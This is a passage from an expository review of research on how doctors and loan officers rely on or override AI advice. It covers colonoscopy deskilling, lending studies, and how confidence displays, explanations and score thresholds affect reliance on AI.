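Regular use of AI might also change how doctors perform without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software that marks possible adenomas on the screen helps doctors find them while it is on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomized trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they did not.

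In a study published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined what happened when the software was off. They used records from four centres in Poland that had introduced it in late 2021. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI, the date of the examination determined whether a colonoscopy used it (American College of Gastroenterology, 2025), so the same doctors continued to do some colonoscopies without it.

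In the three months before the centres introduced the software, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points was statistically significant, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Budzyń and a co-author, Marcin Romańczyk, told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most, and that they saw the drop in several centres and among most of the doctors. They believe it reflects "a genuine change in behavior".

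The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, for example, or the time of year may have mattered. The researchers still found an association after adjusting for some differences between patients, but a comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI would have been much more convincing.

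Even if the AI caused the drop, it may not have damaged the doctors' skill. Doctors who had done thousands of colonoscopies seem unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have searched less actively because they had grown used to waiting for a mark on the screen. If so, a reminder or a few weeks without the software might restore their attention, whereas a lost skill would require retraining.

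Trainees could be at greater risk because they may never acquire the skill. They could also learn from the software, if seeing it mark a small adenoma helps them recognize the next one themselves. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied both possibilities in a prospective trial of doctors with different levels of experience.

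Skill loss would also make the AI's mistakes harder to catch. In the mammography experiment, the least experienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a wrong suggestion. If years of using AI left experienced doctors with the unaided skill of beginners, they might become just as easy to mislead. A hospital could check for skill loss by having its doctors do a small share of cases without AI and comparing their results from year to year.

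## Whether lenders improve on the AI when they override it

Researchers can use scans or cases with known answers to test whether doctors catch an AI's mistakes. Lenders don't find out whether the applicants they turn down would have repaid, so it is hard to judge whether a loan officer was right to overrule a credit model.

Suppose a model recommends denying 100 applicants. An officer approves 20 of them anyway, and 18 repay. If 90 of the 100 would have repaid, the officer would have done equally well on average by picking 20 names at random. If only 50 would have repaid, the officer is very good at finding sound borrowers. The lender can't tell which is true, because the other 80 never got a loan. It also can't find out whether an officer was right to refuse someone the model would have approved.

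Where loan results exist, they arrive late. In their study of the Chinese small-business lender, Chen and colleagues had to drop 6,791 of the 28,198 loans it approved in 2024 because some repayments were not yet due.

Officers may also know things that the model doesn't, such as an applicant's reputation. Economists call facts that are hard to turn into data soft information. One officer at the Chinese company noted that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation, which was now finished. A radiologist and an AI usually look at the same scan, but an officer who talks to the applicant has separate evidence, and could therefore improve even on a model that makes perfect use of its data. An officer could also notice where the model has misused its data.

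### The two errors in lending

A lender can make two kinds of mistake:

| | The applicant would repay | The applicant would default |
|---|---|---|
| **The lender approves** | Right decision: the lender earns interest | Bad approval: the lender loses money |
| **The lender rejects** | Wrongful rejection: a sound borrower goes without a loan | Right decision: the lender avoids a loss |

Approving a bad loan and rejecting a good one rarely cost the same. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $5,000 on one that defaults. An officer who approves applicants the model would have denied must be right more than five times out of six to make money. If 18 of 20 such borrowers repay, the lender gains $8,000. If 16 repay, it loses $4,000, although the officer was right 80% of the time. The lender sees the cost of every bad approval in its accounts, but the applicant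 bears much of the cost of a wrongful rejection.

### Suppliers who could adjust a credit model

Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether lenders' discretion helps. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) cites one in which it helped to predict defaults and another in which loans approved on discretion performed no differently from others. The paper reports a randomized experiment with 428 suppliers that let their customers, close to 500,000 in total, pay later. The suppliers subscribed to a platform whose neural network predicted which customers would pay late and recommended how much credit to give each one. Half of the suppliers got a slider for raising or lowering the recommended amount, while the other half saw only the model's figures.

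Among suppliers with the slider, departures from the recommended amounts grew 18% more than in the other group. These suppliers moved credit from some customers to others without lending more overall. Their average increase was much larger than their average cut, so they seem to have used the slider mainly to lend more to customers they thought the model undervalued.

Because the suppliers were moving credit around, Costello and colleagues measured the average risk of each supplier's whole portfolio. Suppose one customer pays 90% of its bills on time and another pays 70%. With equal credit to both, the average is 80%. If the supplier gives 70% of the credit to the better customer, the average rises to 84%, although neither customer has changed:

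0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% = 84%

Suppliers with the slider saw greater improvements in their customers' later payments and credit scores. The payments are the better evidence, since a credit score is itself a prediction. But the improvement in risk came entirely from private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For all other customers, the two groups of suppliers did about equally well. This fits the idea that people help where the model has little data. It also suggests they help in fewer cases than economists had assumed, because private firms with social media accounts would traditionally have counted as hard to assess too.

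Suppliers also made large adjustments for customers that their competitors wanted. With these customers, suppliers who had the slider took on worse risks than the other group, but their sales orders grew more. A supplier might sensibly accept some late payments to win business, and a model trained only to predict late payment doesn't account for that trade-off. However, the growth in orders isn't enough to tell whether the extra sales were worth the extra risk.

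Of the three main lending studies, this one gives the strongest evidence of cause and effect because it used random assignment. But suppliers without the slider could still depart from the model's advice, so the study compares more discretion with less rather than people with a machine. The experiment was short, and the researchers could not observe why suppliers made each change. Suppliers profit from the sale itself, so their reasons for giving credit differ from a bank's. Costello also served on the advisory board of the company that ran the platform.

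### Evaluators who could see the algorithm's reasons

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) studied loan evaluators working with an algorithm that was already highly accurate. According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Tian Lu's summary of the research, the evaluators first decided on each application alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The experiment's four conditions varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about applicants and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons.

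The evaluators' final decisions were better than both their first decisions and the algorithm's recommendations, with improvements in both correct approvals and correct denials. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the improvement came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. When an algorithm is usually right, frequent overrides can easily reverse more correct recommendations than incorrect ones.

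The disagreements that helped tended to occur when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to conflict with the information it highlighted. For example, it might recommend denying a loan while highlighting the applicant's steady income and clean repayment record. Evaluators were more likely to overrule such recommendations, and more likely to be right when they did. *The Power of Disagreement* reports that differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions also led to more disagreement, but did not improve the results.

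Seeing the algorithm's reasons made evaluators more selective about when they disagreed with it, though they didn't disagree much more often. Seeing the reasons helped only when evaluators had rich information about the applicant. When information was limited, it reduced the benefit of working with the algorithm, perhaps because evaluators had too little to check the reasons against.

Lu and Zhang (2025) found a similar pattern in *1+1 > 2?*, which reports another field experiment, at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only extensive information or only explanations. When they had both, the default rate was significantly lower than with the machine alone. Having both seems to have made evaluators think again and connect facts they had overlooked, which sometimes exposed a mistake by the machine.

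In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, overrides reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing bad approvals. That is good for applicants but doesn't guarantee a profit for the lender. At the costs in the earlier example, two additional defaults would cancel the gain from ten additional sound borrowers, and an increase that small could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The finding also depends on how reliably the researchers could determine whether applicants the evaluators rejected would have repaid.

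The role of contradictions is less certain than the effect of showing reasons, because the researchers varied what evaluators saw but did not assign contradictions at random. An algorithm may contradict itself mostly on borderline applications, where it is more often wrong. Evaluators may also have looked harder for mistakes because they had already committed to their own decision.

### Officers who revise the AI's loans

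At the Chinese company, loan officers decided without an AI from 2016 to 2020, and the AI decided alone from 2021 until officers returned in mid-2023. Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans from 2024, which the company had assigned at random among 24 officers. They compared what officers approved with what the AI had recommended for the same loan. Comparing the periods with and without officers would not be a fair test, because competition increased and the government capped interest rates.

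On average, officers lent more, charged less and gave borrowers longer:

| | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Average profit per loan | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

By this estimate, officers increased profit by about 1,044 yuan per loan, or 8.6%. Their changes raised profit on 57% of the loans and lowered it on the rest, according to Chen and colleagues. After the researchers trimmed the most extreme values, officers' effect on profit still ranged from a loss of 23.6% of the money lent to a gain of 11.4%.

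Chen and colleagues had to estimate what the company would have earned if its officers had followed the AI. In one of their examples, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower took 100,000 yuan, and the company made 5,933 yuan. The researchers assumed that with half the limit, the borrower would have borrowed half as much, which would have earned the company 3,491 yuan at the AI's rate. They credited the officer with the difference of 2,442 yuan.

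But the officer gained this money only by lending more. Each yuan lent would have earned more on the AI's terms (7.0%) than it did on the officer's (5.9%). On average across all the loans, profit was about 9.5% of the credit limit on the AI's terms and 8.1% on the officers'. In the calculation, money that the AI would not have lent earns only the rate at which banks lend to each other. The officers' larger loans were a benefit if the company had spare money and wanted to grow, but much of that benefit might disappear if it could have lent the same money to other small businesses.

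The calculation also assumes that each borrower would have been as likely to default on the AI's terms as on the officer's. Miao Liu of Boston College, discussing the paper by Chen and colleagues, considers this the most troubling assumption. If an officer doubles a loan and the borrower can't repay it, the calculation assumes that the borrower would have defaulted on the smaller loan too, so it leaves out the clearest way an officer can do harm.

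The assumption matters most for the 61% of loans that the AI had recommended denying. Chen and colleagues assumed that if the company had denied one of these loans, it would have lent to somebody else at the previous month's average rate, and that this person would have repaid in the same pattern as the actual borrower. The estimate therefore can't show that the AI was wrong to recommend denying these loans. Overriding a denial was associated with higher estimated profit, but not once the researchers accounted for changes in the loan's amount, rate and term.

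Chen and colleagues repeated their main analysis on only the 15,513 loans with no payment more than ten days late. The overall pattern was similar, although the evidence on soft information was weaker. Permanent losses were too rare for them to study whether officers affected defaults. The company pursues late payers hard, sometimes by contacting their relatives, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy, so riskier lending might cost much more elsewhere.

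### Which of the officers' changes paid off

The differences between loans are more informative than the average. The researchers used officers' written notes to identify soft information, and other records to identify possible conflicts of interest, distrust of the AI and fatigue. This table shows how much higher or lower the officers' contribution to profit was in each situation, as a share of the money lent:

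| Situation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The note mentions support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| The note explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| The note is among the longest quarter | +0.37 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 |
| The note discusses the business's prospects | +0.22 |
| The officer approved the loan at a peak hour | −0.23 |
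| The officer approved the loan around a holiday | −0.39 |
| The officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | −0.48 |
| The employee who handled the application works in a remote area | −0.60 |
| The officer was behind colleagues in approving loans | −0.70 |
| The officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 |
| The borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

Soft information was associated with better decisions, but the differences linked to personal ties and pressure to approve loans were larger. Officers from the borrower's home province did worse, and favouritism seems to have outweighed any extra knowledge they had of the borrower.

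Chen and colleagues interpret the result for borrowers with other loans as algorithm aversion, because they think the AI is better at complicated cases and officers should defer to it. One officer told them that people with over ten years' experience judge better than the model. But whether a borrower has other loans doesn't measure the officer's attitude to the AI, so the result may show only that officers are worse at judging complicated debts, even when they take the AI seriously.

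These comparisons also leave out rejected applicants, because Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping their records. The data therefore omit cases in which an officer heard something worrying and refused a loan. Liu argues that this probably makes the benefit of soft information look too large, and may make the harm from favouritism and pressure look too small. The soft-information results also depend on how much borrowers would have taken under a lower limit. When the researchers assumed that borrowers would have taken the same amount, up to the AI's limit, family support, business prospects and long notes no longer made a significant difference. Chen and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic because borrowers with higher limits generally borrowed more.

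Officers' incentives may matter too. In July 2024 the company began to evaluate them equally on how many loans they approved and on the default rate, which it had not explicitly considered before. The advantage of loans with family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79 points, and the disadvantage of shared home provinces shrank from 1.57 to 0.31. But officers did worse at peak hours and with borrowers who had other loans. There was no comparison group, and the company separated its lending and sales departments around the same time, so the new policy may not explain all of these changes.

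### Missing information or the model's mistakes

The three studies suggest that lenders can gain in both ways. Costello and colleagues found an improvement only where the model had very little data, which suggests that the suppliers had information the model lacked, although the study could not observe what they knew. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, evaluators did best when they spotted a recommendation that didn't make sense. The Chinese officers' notes also suggest that they had information the AI lacked, but that evidence is weaker because it depends on an estimate of what the AI would have earned.

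A lender's best approach therefore depends on whether its officers meet applicants. If they do, they can ask about things that aren't in the model's data. If they only read applications, they have less soft information to add, so the lender might do better to show them the model's reasons, with enough detail to check those reasons.

Some of what looks like soft information could also be built into the model. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examined managers who adjusted a scorecard's risk ratings of commercial loans, mostly medium-risk ones. Simple machine learning algorithms reproduced the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. The managers were partly correcting for differences between industries that the scorecard ignored, which a better model could do by itself. But an algorithm that copies managers will also copy their mistakes, and the few ratings it can't reproduce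 might include their most valuable insights.

Soft information may also become less reliable as applicants use AI. Lu summarizes an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications. The researchers varied the share of applicants who wrote with help from a language model. When 15 to 30% had help, evaluators approved more creditworthy borrowers without an increase in defaults. When 60 to 75% had help, the applications read alike, evaluators put in less effort and their decisions got worse. A half-hour conversation is probably harder to polish than a written application, so lenders have a reason to keep talking to applicants.

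### Who benefits from the overrides

Reducing wrongful rejections helps sound borrowers as a whole, but it may not make lending fairer. One common standard of fairness is that people who would repay should have the same chance of approval whatever their group. Suppose two groups each contain 100 such people, and a model wrongly rejects 10 in one group and 30 in the other. Officers then override the model and approve eight of those rejected in the first group and two in the second. Wrongful rejections fall by ten, but the gap between the groups' wrongful rejection rates grows from 20 percentage points to 26.

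Human judgement can add this kind of bias. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) found that evaluators on an online microloan platform favoured women, partly out of preference and partly because of their beliefs about who would repay. Lu's summary describes simulations in which removing either bias made lending fairer and more profitable. Even algorithms trained on the evaluators' biased decisions were less biased than the evaluators. But in the experiment by Lu and Zhang, gender gaps shrank when evaluators had both extensive information and explanations.

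A lender that gives officers discretion should therefore check for bad approvals and wrongful rejections separately in each group. It can count bad approvals from its own records. To estimate wrongful rejections, it would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants it normally refuses, with enough people from each group to compare them.

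## Which information helps people reject wrong advice and keep right advice

Officers and doctors who overrule an AI improve on it only if they pick the right cases. Designers have tried showing users how accurate a system is, how confident it is or how it reached its answer, and making them think before they see its advice. Some of these measures lead people to follow more right advice and less wrong advice. Others just make people follow all advice more often or less often.

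A display can raise a doctor's final accuracy without helping them tell right advice from wrong, because following all advice more often improves accuracy if the AI is right often enough. Suppose a doctor follows 70% of an AI's right answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and 50% of its wrong ones, and a new display raises both rates by ten points. If the AI gets 80 questions right, the doctor's score rises from 66 to 72. If it gets only 40 right, the score falls from 58 to 56. A display that made the doctor follow 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones would raise the score with either AI, to 76 with the more accurate one and 68 with the other.

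### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested several displays on 272 US adults recruited online. Participants read a few facts about a person in California, such as age, education and type of job, and guessed whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. They made 40 guesses for money after ten practice rounds, and learned after each one whether it was right. Four groups saw suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time, and a fifth worked alone:

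| What participants saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's suggestion | 79.0% |
| The suggestion, after learning that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The suggestion and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The suggestion, the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only participants who saw the AI's confidence scores or its accuracy for similar people did significantly better than those without AI. The researchers calculated accuracy for similar people by training a decision tree to predict where the AI would be right. The tree grouped people by their characteristics, and the display showed the share of each group that the AI had classified correctly. A lender could use the same method to show a loan officer that a credit model is less accurate for new businesses.

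The researchers also measured how each kind of information changed the odds that people would follow a suggestion, compared with seeing the suggestion alone. Doubling the odds would take someone who follows 80% of suggestions to 89%. They had chosen the AI's eight wrong suggestions so that the confidence score and the accuracy for similar people were below 80% for four of them, a useful warning, and misleadingly high for the other four:

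| Added information | Right suggestions | Wrong suggestions with a warning | Wrong suggestions with a misleadingly high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | +32% | +38% (not significant) | +31% (not significant) |
| Confidence | +106% | −39% | +179% |
| Accuracy for similar people | +123% | −45% | +88% |

The overall accuracy figure seems to have made people follow all suggestions a little more, which makes sense because the figure is the same for every case. The other two kinds of information made people more selective, but only when that information correctly indicated whether the advice was right. When the AI was wrong and the figure was high, people followed its advice more than they did without a figure.

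In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) use such results to argue that clinical software should show physicians how well it has done on similar past cases. They cite an experiment with the same displays and number of participants (272) as the income study. It is probably the same experiment, in which case the participants were members of the public guessing incomes, not physicians. The paper also describes the information about similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, but the income study supports a weaker claim. People followed confidently wrong suggestions somewhat less with this information than with confidence scores, but the difference was not significant, and they still followed them more than people who saw only the suggestion.

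A hospital trying this would also have to decide which past cases count as similar. A narrow group resembles the patient more closely but contains fewer cases. If an accuracy of 82.5% came from 33 right answers in 40 cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 68% and 91%.

### Confidence labels that match the answer

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of misleading confidence labels by giving 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a suggestion labelled as high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The suggestions were scripted so that half were right. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when a right suggestion was labelled high confidence or a wrong one low confidence, but by only 2 points when those labels were reversed.

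People whose first answer was wrong were much more likely to reject right suggestions that came with low confidence. The researchers used an index on which values above 1 mean that these people reject right advice more often than they accept it. The index was 0.54 when right suggestions came with high confidence and 6.29 when they came with low confidence. Low confidence in right advice can therefore be as much of a problem as high confidence in wrong advice.

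The researchers knew the answers when they assigned the labels, so a real system would probably achieve less than the 20 points. Even a perfectly calibrated system sometimes gives wrong answers with high confidence, and the labels on those answers would mislead people in the same way.

### Showing a threshold instead of a score

These displays all add information, but Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose removing some. For example, the software would show a loan officer only that an applicant's chance of repaying is above a threshold, such as 50%, rather than the exact figure of 63%. This can help someone who gives the score too little weight, but not someone who already uses it perfectly.

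The threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Approving a loan is worthwhile if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, which happens when the chance of repayment is above:

loss from a default / (loss from a default + gain from a repaid loan)

The threshold is 50% if the two amounts are equal. It is 83% for the lender in the earlier example, which loses five times as much from a default as it gains from a repaid loan.

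Suppose gains and losses are equal and the AI has already taken everything in the application into account. The officer should then approve everyone with a score above 50%. Instead, the officer averages the AI's score with their own estimate, and so counts the facts in the application twice. If the officer sees only that a score is above 50%, they assume it is 80%, the average for such applicants. Three applicants who should all get loans might fare like this:

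| Officer's own estimate | AI's score | Decision after seeing the score | Decision after seeing "above 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | Deny (average 45%) | Approve (average 55%) |
| 30% | 95% | Approve (average 62.5%) | Approve (average 55%) |
| 10% | 95% | Approve (average 52.5%) | Deny (average 45%) |

The message helps the applicant with a score of 60% by grouping them with stronger applicants. But an applicant with a score of 95% then no longer stands out, which matters when the officer has a very low opinion of them. The method improves decisions overall if mild disagreements, like the one about the applicant with 60%, are more common than extreme ones. That is likely when the officer and the AI judge the same facts.

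Dreyfuss and Hoong prove a more general result, under fairly mild assumptions about how the officer reasons. If the officer misweighs the full score and the designer knows what the officer thinks of each applicant, there is always a threshold that works better than the full score. Designers don't normally know what the officer thinks, and without that knowledge the best single threshold is approximately the one that somebody with only the AI's score would use to decide. The approximation is good if moving the threshold slightly would hardly change who follows the message, and if the cases in which people follow it are typical of all cases.

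### The test with loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the idea on 149 loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 real applications from the lender Home Credit, ten in each of five conditions, and earned ten cents for every right decision. These were the results:

| What specialists saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| The application only | 67.8% |
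| The application and the AI's score | 69.8% |
| The application and whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| The application and whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| The application and whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

Rewards for right approvals and right denials were equal, so the theory favoured a threshold of 50. With that threshold, specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate than with the full score and 6 points more accurate than without AI. Adjusting for differences between applications reduced the advantage over the full score to 2.9 points, which was still significant. They also decided about 7% faster than with the full score. The other thresholds didn't help, so simplifying the score alone was not enough.

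Once the AI's score was known, the specialists' own estimates didn't help predict who would repay. The result depends on this condition, which many lenders won't meet. The specialists couldn't tell which of the AI's recommendations were wrong, so they would have done best to follow all of them, which would have made them right 82% of the time. The threshold led them to follow the AI more often, mainly by getting them to approve sound borrowers they would otherwise have refused, but it didn't help them spot the AI's mistakes.

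An officer who has information the AI lacks might do worse with a threshold than with the full score. Suppose an officer knows about a new contract that the AI missed. If the AI's score is 45%, the contract might raise the applicant's real chance of repaying to 65%. If the score is 5%, the same evidence would raise it only to about 11%. An officer who sees only "below 50%" in both cases can't tell which applicant to approve. The officers at the Chinese lender interview applicants, so they might need the full score, though the experiment didn't test people in their position.

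Evidence from another setting is less favourable. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied people recruited online to check facts with an AI's help. According to Dreyfuss and Hoong, grouping the AI's scores in that study did not improve on showing them in full. Agarwal and colleagues' method gives the average score in each group rather than a simple yes or no. The people and the task also differed, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

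A single threshold may not suit everyone, even within one bank. Men and women were about equally accurate without AI, but the 50% threshold raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by only 2.6. Dreyfuss and Hoong used each specialist's past decisions to estimate which threshold would suit them best. Their model would move 30% of specialists to a threshold of 70% and 15% to a threshold of 30%, for a predicted average gain of 2.5 points.

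The researchers planned to test that prediction on 200 to 300 loan specialists. According to their registration, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025), half would get personal thresholds, and the rest would get either the standard threshold or the display that had worked best on average. The registration was last updated in May 2025, before the trial was due to end in June, and lists no results. So the 2.5 points remain a prediction, based on only ten decisions by each specialist in each condition.

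### Why explanations can make wrong answers more convincing

An explanation helps people judge an answer only if wrong answers tend to come with worse explanations. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and gives a convincing explanation for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A doctor who finds an explanation convincing should then be only slightly more confident in the answer:

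0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.82

Most people's confidence would probably rise by much more than two percentage points, and they would then trust many wrong answers too much. If only 30% of wrong answers had convincing explanations, a convincing explanation would justify 92% confidence in the answer. An unconvincing explanation would lower the doctor's confidence to 36%, which is a good reason to reject the answer.

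Whether users can spot a wrong answer depends partly on what they can check. A heat map shows which part of a scan influenced the AI, but a map centred on a harmless vessel loop can look as reasonable as one centred on an aneurysm. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) argue in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* that such maps don't let a physician verify the answer. They make the same criticism of Shapley values, which score how much each piece of data contributed to a prediction.

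Fregosi and colleagues describe research on a "white-box paradox", in which explanations make wrong advice seem reliable, and on cases where an incoherent explanation leads people to reject right advice. Language models often generate an explanation separately from the answer, and such an explanation could easily have either effect.

In a study by Gor and colleagues, trivia players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question, which the players could check. But superficial similarities and the presence of quotes also made players trust an explanation, even though coherent reasoning and a proper understanding of the question were better signs that the AI was right.

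Explanations can help clinicians too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. But the review also found signs of over-reliance or related biases in three of the 11 studies where clinicians' trust generally matched the AI's competence. These problems arose especially when explanations seemed very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

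*Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a study of conversational AI in medical diagnosis, cites research suggesting that good explanations can partly make up for trust lost through poor reliability. This is a problem if the system is still unreliable, because its users were right to lose trust.

### An assistant that clinicians could question

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* tested a more elaborate kind of explanation with kidney specialists and obstetric clinicians. Its AI assistant, AICare, predicted the risk of death within a year for patients with kidney failure and the risk of premature birth for pregnant women. It showed how the risk had changed over time and which test results had contributed most. Clinicians could click on any point to see the underlying values. A language model also wrote a short summary with recommendations.

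This design let clinicians catch some errors by comparing the AI's reasons with the patient's record. One chief physician noticed that the summary mentioned a digestive disease although the recorded value for it was zero. Another distrusted the system when it gave great weight to a blood marker, which contradicted established knowledge in that context. Clinicians can make such checks only when the data plainly conflict with the explanation or when they have enough expertise to recognize a bad reason.

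Senior clinicians checked more than juniors did. In screen recordings of 12 participants, the nine seniors inspected points on the risk curve an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 times for the three juniors. The seniors also compared past trends with current results about four times as often. The juniors seemed to use the assistant's analysis as a starting point for their own, which makes them more vulnerable to its errors.

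But a surprising reason can be useful. One doctor, who usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, said the AI's emphasis on sodium and a hormone had broadened her thinking. The study doesn't establish how often the predictions with odd explanations were wrong, so we can't tell whether clinicians who rejected implausible explanations were rejecting wrong predictions.

The accuracy results are also inconclusive. The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight people, and the rise from 62.5% to 72.5% with the assistant was not statistically significant. The five seniors improved from 56% to 80%, while the three juniors fell from 73% to 60%. This pattern fits the idea that an explanation is most useful to someone able to challenge it, but each person judged only five patients with the assistant and five without it, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

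### Warnings about what an AI does badly

Developers can also describe a system's weaknesses before people start using it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* gave participants different introductions to a program that classified skin lesions. Some people saw no examples of its predictions, while others saw confident ones, unconfident ones or one of each. A fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the program's prediction.

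Examples alone made no reliable difference to how well trust matched performance, whether they showed the program at its best or at its worst. The warning about distorted photographs made a difference compared with seeing no examples, but only in some analyses. When people rated individual predictions, the difference was significant for trust on three of the six measures of the program's performance, and for estimated accuracy on four of the six.

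The weak effect is unsurprising, since participants couldn't tell from the warning which of the 15 predictions to doubt. A warning would probably be more useful beside a blurred photograph than in an introduction that people read before seeing any cases. The income study's display of accuracy for similar people was closer to this, because it changed from case to case.

### Making people decide first

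Another approach leaves the advice unchanged but makes people commit to an answer before they see it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It should help people who would otherwise accept the AI's answer without thinking, because they can compare it with their own.

Wrong advice can still mislead people who decide on their own first. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified 24 cases, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Their accuracy rose by 3% when the advice was right and fell by 7% when it was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so deciding first may still have prevented some mistakes.

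An AI's agreement can also make people keep a wrong answer. In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournaments, when one AI agreed with a team's wrong first answer, the team failed to take available correct advice 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were especially prone to this. A doctor who has already made a diagnosis might treat one program's agreement as confirmation and ignore another program that disagrees.

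Dreyfuss and Hoong found no systematic effect when they varied whether loan specialists estimated an applicant's chance of repaying before seeing the AI's advice. Giving an estimate is a weaker commitment than approving or denying the loan, which may explain the result. The reanalysis by Guo and colleagues of predictions about defendants suggests that deciding first mainly changes how often people follow an AI, not how well they choose when to follow it. If so, having doctors decide first would suit a department where they accept too much advice, but could do harm in one where they already reject too much.

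### Learning from outcomes

People might learn when to trust an AI if they found out which of its answers were right. Gor and colleagues' teams improved with practice. Their share of wrong answers on the collaborative questions fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds, though some of that improvement may have come from weaker teams dropping out before the final rounds. Participants in the income study also found out the right answer every time, yet those who saw only the AI's suggestions did hardly better than people without AI. Feedback on 50 cases, including practice, was apparently not enough to teach them where the AI was weak.

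A doctor has the same difficulty if the AI makes only a few mistakes of each kind. Showing the doctor how accurate the AI was on similar cases avoids this problem, because that figure combines outcomes from many doctors' patients.

Users can also give a system feedback by correcting its mistakes. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, found that this can distort trust. In one experiment, people checked a program that drew boxes around objects in pictures. Those who had to correct the boxes trusted the program less and thought it less accurate than those who only marked its answers as right or wrong. Whether they believed it was learning from them made no significant difference. All groups thought the program was getting worse, although its accuracy stayed the same.

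The results were different in two further experiments with a more subjective task, in which people adjusted the list of words a program used to identify a text's topic. Correcting the list did not reduce their trust, and all groups thought the program was improving when it wasn't. A radiologist who spends the day redrawing an AI's marks might come to think it worse than it is, and would need to see its measured accuracy as well as the mistakes they corrected.

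## Whether a human reviewer makes AI advice more trusted, and whether that trust is earned

A radiologist can compare an AI's mark with the scan, but the patient usually can't check the AI or the radiologist. A bank customer whose adviser has consulted a model is in a similar position. People who depend on a human and an AI together mostly say they want the human there. In the survey experiment Wighton describes, a clinician's presence increased trust. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports that people were 18.4% more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit if a clinician was present.

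Trusting AI advice more when a human has reviewed it makes sense if the reviewer catches the AI's mistakes. But doctors often follow wrong advice, and loan officers sometimes overrule good advice, so a reviewer may make advice more trusted without making it more accurate.

### The savings-bank experiment

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested this at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. The advice for each loan included a recommendation on whether to invest and a rating of the default risk on a seven-level scale.

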